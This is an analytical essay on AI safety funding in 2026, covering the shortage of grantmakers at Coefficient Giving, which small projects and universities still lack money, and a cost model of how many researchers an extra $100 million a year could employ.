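Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker who is now at Astralis, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate in about 20 minutes and had little confidence in it. When he included programme leaders and advisers, his estimate rose to 70 to 90. Manifund's list adds up to about 140 staff, but that includes people in operations and communications.

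If 30 to 60 people had to give away $1.85 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million. This is consistent with *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), in which Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

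Hazell's colleague Jake Mendel says that when the technical safety team isn't doing something people want, this is often because the team hasn't had the capacity to think about it much. Hazell regularly saw proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them, even though they might have been good enough to fund.

Muehlhauser and Hazell had a reason to stress the shortage, since both were encouraging readers to become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours says it has heard about the same shortage from other major funders, though its own main funder is Coefficient.

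The blogger Scott Alexander raised a good objection in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's part-time recommenders look into such groups for a month or two and then give them millions. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same, if that works.

Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might want money from someone other than Coefficient, or might have started to need more only after its last grant. He said others were waiting for Coefficient to review them, or would spend the extra money on work below Coefficient's standard. He added that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

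If Coefficient only wanted to move money, it could give more to groups it already trusts, and it has begun to. Its average grant in the public database rose from about $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in 2026, even though the database omits $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff time limits how many projects Coefficient can examine more than it limits how much Coefficient can spend.

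Good projects may be scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was still Open Philanthropy, said that a lack of grantmakers had held back its work. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Advertising for founders on that scale suggests that the funder has more money than good proposals.

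To an applicant, a shortage of grantmakers looks the same as a shortage of money. Raising salaries could help recruit more grantmakers. Paying all 75 of Coefficient's AI-related staff an extra $200,000 a year would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of what it plans to give. If that brought in even one more good grantmaker, it could release at least $30 million in grants.

It isn't clear how many more people Coefficient could hire. Muehlhauser says that it has hired fewer people than planned in some rounds, but also that it can train only a limited number of junior staff before it needs more experienced managers. In October, a month after Coefficient said staff time was its main limit, its careers page listed no open roles, though it may have just finished a hiring round.

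Other funders have fewer staff. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million with about one full-time employee. Faster decisions can mean more mistakes, and SFF's 2026 round led to confusion, delays and one grant that it publicly withdrew. It is hard to judge whether the delays at Coefficient do more harm than such mistakes, because nobody publishes how rejected or late projects would have turned out.

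### Who is still short of money

Large research nonprofits show few signs of a money shortage. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for compute and higher salaries, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, SFF and Coefficient among FAR.AI's supporters, so Coefficient is not the only large source of funding.

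Small projects, by contrast, seem to be short of money. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new fund hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the fund had only $1 million and supported 33. Funding all 91 at the average grant of about $30,300 would have cost about $2.8 million. The endorsements roughly show what the fund would have supported with more money, but they don't prove that the projects are good, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere.

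The shortage should be easy to relieve because the sums are small. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 grants, almost all of them in 2026, averaging about $7,200. It also offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, up from its original forecast of $15 million to $25 million.

Universities probably lack long-term money for AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. A $300,000 award over two years would pay for roughly one postdoctoral researcher, including overheads, but a PhD takes longer than two years and a faculty post can last decades. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship. By 1 November, no awards had been published from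 the three calls for AI safety proposals that Schmidt closed in 2026, so slow decisions may also be part of the problem.

To test this properly, someone would have to ask safety professors how many good PhD applicants and postdocs they turned away for lack of funding. No such survey seems to exist.

The British government institute has a large budget, so its pay rules probably limit it more than its total funding does. The American centre's $10 million would be too small even if it could fill every post at its current pay. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says government institutes have struggled to keep staff. One likely example is Geoffrey Irving, who had joined the British institute but now leads Resolution with $160 million from Coefficient. Philanthropy can fund the field faster than governments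 can, but it can also compete with them for the same people.

### What another $100 million a year would buy

The number of researchers that extra money could employ depends on what each one costs:

researchers = $100 million ÷ (salary × (1 + overhead rate) + compute).

Overheads include benefits, office space and support staff. The salaries below are near the middle of the ranges each kind of employer advertises, while the overhead rates and compute budgets are assumptions. The last column assumes that one researcher in five is experienced enough to supervise the other four.

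| Employer | Salary | Overhead | Compute | Cost per researcher | Researchers | Of whom supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American university, postdoctoral | $80,000 | 60% | $20,000 | $148,000 | 676 | 135 |
| London nonprofit | $200,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $350,000 | 286 | 57 |
| Bay Area nonprofit | $350,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $625,000 | 160 | 32 |

There are probably enough juniors for any of these. At least 1,300 people finishing fellowships in 2026 may not find an opening. Even if only half were good enough, that would be 650 people, more than the 541 juniors in the university row.

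Supervisors are harder to find. The London nonprofits would need 57, or about 4% of all technical safety researchers, most of whom already have work. If they could recruit only 20 without taking them from other safety organisations, they could hire 80 juniors. These 100 researchers would cost $35 million, leaving $65 million unspent.

They could use the remaining $65 million to recruit experienced people from frontier companies. If each supervisor cost $1.9 million a year, Anthropic's average staff cost, a team of one supervisor and four juniors would cost $3.3 million. The money would pay for 19 such teams, or 95 more researchers. The full $100 million would then employ 195 people instead of 286, or fewer if the first 20 supervisors asked for the same pay. Money can therefore relieve a shortage of experienced researchers, but each additional team costs almost twice as much as the first ones.
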